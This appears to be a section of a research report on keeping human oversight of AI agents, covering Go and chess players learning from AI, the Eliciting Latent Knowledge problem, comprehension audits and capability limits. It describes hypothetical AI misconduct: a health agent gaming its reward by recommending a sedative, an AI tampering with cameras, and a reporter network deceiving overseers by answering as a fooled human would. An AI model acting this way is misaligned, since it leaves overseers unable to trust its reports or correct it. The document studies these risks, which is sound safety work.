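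The sample is very small, and the gains range from one puzzle to five. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts, calculated in the usual way. With a standard error of 0.32, the average gain would be uncertain by about 0.7 puzzles in either direction, but it would probably still be above zero.

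The cause of the gain is less clear. Unlike the AI students, the grandmasters had no comparison group that studied ordinary positions. They may have just learned to look for stranger moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, though they think the first is less likely with players this experienced. They call the study a proof of concept.

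Chess also has a clear standard of success. Matching AlphaZero's move is a sensible goal because its wins show that it plays better than people. A doctor who studied the health agent's choices in the same way might learn to recommend the sedative. Her score for matching the agent would rise, and she would need evidence beyond the agent's choices to discover that she had learned a mistake.

### What Go players learned from AI

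Professional Go players have been learning from AI on a much larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and compared the two:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

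If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player's move had a quality of 97. By this measure, professionals barely improved for 66 years, then improved sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

They also departed from known sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, the first move in a game that departed from every previously recorded sequence was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.09 points worse, so players lost much less by experimenting.

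Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in moves 21 to 50, when almost every game is new. However, professionals train with programs like KataGo, so a mistake they had picked up from such a program could count as an improvement.

Go players seem to have learned more from seeing a program's analysis than from seeing only its moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found no meaningful improvement after they saw AlphaGo's moves. The improvement came only after October 2017, when open-source programs let players see the expected continuation and the chance of winning, and it was limited to players with access to AI.

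The researchers conclude that people learn from seeing an AI's reasoning and not just its actions. But the programs showed only predictions and probabilities, with no reasons in words. They also let players try any move and see the reply, so practice may have helped as much as the display did. Either way, the result is encouraging for overseers, because people learned from the display without anyone translating it into explanations.

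Choi, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, found larger improvements among younger players, weaker players, and players in countries with more exposure to AI. If the same holds elsewhere, the most senior experts may be slow to learn from the agents they oversee.

Copying a program's style is also easier than matching its judgement. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals leave more of these connected problems open at once, which brings them closer to the AI programs. The trend began around 2008, so AlphaGo cannot have started it, but it peaked in the years just after AlphaGo's victory. In balanced games, people's error rates still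 rise as these problems accumulate, while AI programs' rates seem to stay low. An overseer might likewise become comfortable with an agent's complicated plans before she can judge them reliably.

Go players also had years to study a game with fixed rules, but an agent that keeps learning may change faster than people can study it.

### New words, and strategies too long to explain

Teaching by example works when experts have time for dozens of puzzles, but colleagues usually explain things in words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share. The Go term "shoulder hit" shows why this could help, because it covers a class of moves and lets players who know it discuss move 37 without describing every stone nearby. Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word should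 be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

As a demonstration, they created one word that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. Because people already understood both ideas, the demonstration supports using new words to instruct a model but provides little evidence that people could learn an unfamiliar concept from a model this way. Such concepts can be hard to describe. Schut and colleagues warned that their description of the concept behind the bishop's detour might not fully capture it.

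The method could also miss plans that depend on several concepts together or on a more complicated pattern, because it looks for one concept per plan, in the form of a simple weighted sum.

Some strategies may have no short explanation. An AI system can outperform people by calculating more, without using any concept that people lack. For example, computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. A player can look up the right move at every turn without learning a general rule for finding it.

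The health agent might similarly recommend late dinners to one person and early ones to another because of thousands of small regularities in its records. A doctor could summarise this as "dinner time should suit the patient", but she could not use that summary to decide what to recommend to the next patient or to recognise when the agent is wrong.

### The diamond in the vault

An overseer might train a second network to answer questions about what an agent knows, instead of learning the agent's concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, explains why this is difficult.

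*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the problem using a diamond in a vault. An AI protects the diamond by operating traps and other controls, while people watch through cameras. The AI has a network, called the predictor, that forecasts what the cameras will show. A robber, or the AI itself, could tamper with the cameras so that they still show the diamond after it is gone. The predictor may contain the information that the diamond will be stolen, because it has to account for the tampering to forecast the picture correctly.

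The overseer therefore trains a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" She trains it on cases where people can check the answer. The reporter could do well on these cases in at least two ways. A *direct translator* answers from the information encoded in the predictor's activations. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer.

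| What happens | Cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A robber takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get perfect scores if people judge every training case correctly, so training does not favor the honest one, the direct translator. When people make mistakes, the direct translator scores worse than the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a fake picture fools them in 50. The direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels, while the human simulator matches all 10,000. More careful checking would mean fewer wrong labels, but the overseer needs the reporter most in cases that people cannot check.

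Probes face the same difficulty. The Sokoban probe learned from what the agent later did, so its labels were right. A probe for whether the health agent's user is well rested would have to learn from somebody's judgement, perhaps that of a doctor looking at the tracker. It might then pick out activations that predict the doctor's opinion rather than how rested the user is. Changing those activations and watching the agent's behaviour would not show which of the two the probe had found, because an agent rewarded for the tracker's readings may pay little attention to how rested the user really is.

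In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a suggestion to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the cameras show the same picture, while the direct translator's answer can also depend on things the cameras miss. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick any situation that fits the picture, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary as much as the designers wanted without revealing anything about the diamond.

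The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach that doesn't use a reporter, so nobody has to translate the predictor's knowledge into words. The approach identifies the normal reason the predictor predicts a diamond on camera, which is that the diamond stays where it is. If the predictor predicts the same picture for a different reason, the system raises an alarm.

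This could catch the sedative, because in ordinary cases the agent would expect long hours of recorded sleep when the user is healthily tired, and here it would expect them because a drug keeps her still. But evening walks and late dinners might also work in a way that appears in none of the ordinary cases, so this would flag them too. The overseer would know that both plans needed testing, but not which was the discovery.

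## Halting development when people no longer understand it

Whatever method overseers use, they will meet some plans that they cannot read, test or have explained to them. An organisation can decide in advance to stop work when that happens. To do this, it needs a way to find out what its people understand and a rule for stopping when they understand too little. The proposals so far concern AI companies, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors and some of the people in charge admit that they no longer understand that work.

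### Signs that people are losing track

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result, all of which a person can do without understanding the work.

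Some researchers say people are already losing their understanding of AI development. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI writes that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models, and admits to barely looking at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says people were still reading the code one or two model generations ago, but now have little choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what the first has written. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks for reasons the employee can't work out.

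These are anecdotes, perhaps from unusually heavy users, but experiments have found similar effects. In 2026 Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI left them worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average did not make them significantly faster. Experts might lose less when working on a system they know well, but whenever an agent writes a new component, the people who approve it are new to it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents harm understanding while improving productivity. That combination is more tempting, because a company can easily measure the extra output but may not notice the lost understanding until something breaks.

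### Too much to read or too hard to follow

People can lose track of agents' work because there is too much of it or because it is too difficult to understand. Suppose ten engineers can each carefully read 1,000 lines of code a day, and their agents write 50,000. The engineers will miss 80% of the code, even if every line is ordinary. The company could fix this by hiring forty more readers or by having the agents write less. Neither fix would have helped with AlphaGo's move 37, which puzzled commentators even though they could see the whole board.

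Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They looked for signs of this in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. Per thousand lines, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments as in early 2024 on pull requests with traces of AI use, and 46% as many on the rest.

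Nearly three times as much code, with 36–46% as many comments per line, gives about the same total number of comments as before, or slightly more. This calculation is rough because the figures for code and comments cover different groups of contributors. But the result is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to spread over more and more code.

Other explanations are possible. Reviewers may leave routine remarks to automated tools, or the code may need fewer remarks. People also still reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, as they had in 2024. The share was typically about eight points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Review was weakest for 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early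 2024 but less than 30% later, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. These figures don't show what happens inside the companies. Bodkin and colleagues treat such counts as hints about where to look and propose testing people's understanding directly.

### How a comprehension audit works

Under one proposal, independent auditors who are experts in AI work inside a company for months, with access to its code, plans and experiments. They select a *contribution*, a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training method. Whoever directed the agents and accepted the results has to answer for all of the work, even if hundreds of agents were involved.

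The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lack of human review. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Both figures assume that auditors catch every failure in the contributions they audit. If they missed half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17.

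The auditors study the contribution before telling the team about the audit, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to learn the answers. Over perhaps ninety minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They must also disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

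The required depth depends on the subject. Suppose the makers of the health agent have just added daily steps to its reward.

| Required depth | Subjects | What auditors might ask about the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, reasons for decisions | Why do steps count, and what happens when the tracker is in a drawer? |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | What did the trial show about sleep, and were there any odd readings? |
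| Limited | Model internals, root causes of the model's behaviour | Nothing beyond what the industry generally knows |

The team passes, passes conditionally or fails. A conditional pass means that the gap is in a less important area and the team has a deadline for closing it. A single critical gap means the team fails. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. A team that avoids the meeting faces the same restrictions as one that fails, until the meeting takes place. Restrictions remain in force during an appeal. The company is not supposed to discipline individuals for a failure or count it against them in performance reviews.

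### What the audit leaves out

An audit could well expose the problem with the sedative. If the designers had to explain how their reward can fail, someone might realise that the tracker counts lying still as sleep. Many of the faults that lead agents to cheat are in rewards and training tasks, which people can understand if they take the time.

But the audit does not require anyone to know why the trained network acts as it does. Bodkin and colleagues defend this exemption by arguing that nobody can explain such networks yet, so a stricter test would fail every team. They are right, but the exemption covers most of what makes an experiential agent hard to oversee. DeepMind's engineers would probably have passed an audit of AlphaGo easily. They had designed its networks and its search and could explain both in detail, but they could not have told Michael Redmond during the game whether move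 37 was good.

The standard also refers to the level of understanding that "prevails in the industry". If companies switched to agents whose reasoning nobody could follow, that level would fall, and teams could meet the standard while understanding their agents less.

Agents that keep learning raise a further problem, because an audit examines work that somebody directed and approved. When the health agent updates itself overnight, nobody directs or approves the changes. The auditors could ask its makers to explain how it learns, but not what it learned in a given update.

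A company could refuse to release any agent whose decisions its staff could not explain. Current methods of interpreting neural networks cannot provide such explanations for advanced AI, so this rule would amount to a ban on it, which some people want. Anyone who does not want a ban has to accept that an audit can show that people understand how they built an agent, but much less about whether they understand how it thinks.

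### How much understanding is enough

Lin and colleagues proposed a *cognitive integrity threshold* in 2026, a level of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty because the overseer still approves the work, but her approval no longer depends on whether it is sound. They suggest testing people periodically without AI help and requiring the institution to act when understanding falls too low. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this proposal does not specify how to apply the threshold to the leading AI companies or what exactly should stop. They try to specify both through their own audits.

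Setting the threshold still takes judgement, because an auditor has to decide which gaps are critical. No one has shown that teams that pass make fewer dangerous mistakes than teams that fail. A company could begin to find out by comparing each team's audit grade with the faults later found in its work.

European law has a similar gap. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, but does not say how well. The requirement also covers only the system's overseers, not the engineers who developed it. Rules that start to apply at release also come too late to address some of the risk, because companies use their strongest models internally first, and some of the serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet public.

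Regulators in other fields examine people. Nuclear reactor operators, for example, have to pass licensing exams. But a reactor works on principles that physicists understand, so the examiners know the right answers.

### Costs and ways to cheat

Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Comprehension audits would slow review further. The audit meetings take little time, but a team that might be audited has to understand everything it approves, even if it is never audited.

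The auditors' work could also take a lot of staff time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months examining one published argument that a Gemini model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They raised substantial new concerns, but they had little contact with the company and could not tell which of its teams would use the model or whether the company had relied on the argument when it released the model. At that rate, 17 reviews a quarter would occupy about 23 people full time. Auditors who already worked inside a company should be faster, but nobody has yet run a comprehension audit, so the staff time needed is unknown.

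Two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted solutions even if only one of them has learned anything, and testing them without AI does seem to reveal the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. The results fit the idea that tests without AI screen out people who let it replace practice and admit those who use it alongside practice. This may not carry over to auditors, who have to judge explanations rather than solve problems with known answers.

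A team has good reason to give a convincing explanation even if it doesn't have a true one. No individual loses a bonus for failing, but a failure delays a release that colleagues may have worked on for months. The short notice makes cramming harder, and auditors can ignore a well-briefed spokesperson who had no part in the work. The auditors may be under pressure too, especially if the company pays them or could withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer auditors the company cannot choose.

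When the work is difficult, even independent auditors may not notice that the engineers have misunderstood it. The engineers may have learned what they know about a contribution from the AI system that wrote it, and the auditors may use AI to prepare their questions. If the system's explanation is clear and plausible but wrong, the engineers can repeat it in good faith and the auditors may find that it matches their notes. An auditor could make the test harder to pass by planting a fault in a copy of the work and asking the team to find it without AI.

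### Limiting how far AI gets ahead

Companies could limit how far AI gets ahead of people, instead of testing whether people have kept up. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore say AI companies should agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can become, and pass each limit only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

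The main measure they suggest is perplexity, which shows how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers usually give its logarithm, also called the loss:

log-perplexity = average of −log p(the actual next token)

Using natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Jakub Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that new abilities have appeared as this score has fallen.

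| Log-perplexity | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of a chain of thought |
| About 0.76 | A 2026 model | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Unknown, but probably transformative |

Pachocki wants companies to agree not to cross some level of perplexity until they reach a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Perplexity has been informative since GPT-2, while most tests of ability become useless within a few years because models get nearly everything right.

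It is an odd measure of AI's lead over people, however, because people have no score on the scale. OpenAI calculated these figures on its own internal code, so other companies cannot directly compare their figures with these. Pachocki also concedes that no one knows how low the number can go, and that near that limit a small improvement could mean a large jump in intelligence.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which can make it far more capable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, with a general index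 of capability that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Companies could also game the measure. The limit would apply only to the first stage of training, so it would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, where a faulty reward can teach a model to cheat, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

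That objection is especially strong for the agents Silver and Sutton want. A limit on loss would push companies towards training agents through experience, which is the kind of training most likely to produce strategies that people cannot follow. An agent that had never learned from human text, like the one Ineffable Intelligence's investor describes, would have no meaningful score.

Kaplan and OpenAI disagree less than this suggests, because OpenAI proposes to use perplexity together with other evaluations. Kaplan would rely on tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors inside each company. These would catch a model like o3, but they might miss an agent that is far better than people in one field and poor at everything else, as AlphaGo was.

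Pachocki has also made a promise that does not depend on other companies. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said that if OpenAI's ability to monitor its models fell below a limit it has not published, the company would "withhold scaling" until it could "regain enough confidence," according to TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*. Outsiders don't know the limit, so they cannot tell how close Astra came to it or whether a later model has crossed it. The promise has some credibility because OpenAI says that in September it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to work on safety and security, and that this set it back against its rivals.

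### Who has to comply

None of these measures binds a company that does not volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither promise covers testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues recommend a trial of comprehension audits, but even that would not oblige a company to stop anything.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, does not think promises are enough and calls for mandatory safety standards for continued development, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026),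 he would let regulators block models without adequate safeguards, and would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics quoted in that article think this is too weak. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI, but it has not become law.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The wait does not apply to work that Anthropic classifies as safety research.

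A waiting period gives people time to study a model, but it ends on a fixed date whether or not they understand it. A comprehension audit halts development until people understand the work, so the halt could last a week or, if the agent is strange enough, indefinitely.

Companies often argue that any delay would hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A national rule would therefore be tolerable, but a single American company that halts for an audit could still fall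 behind domestic rivals that carry on.
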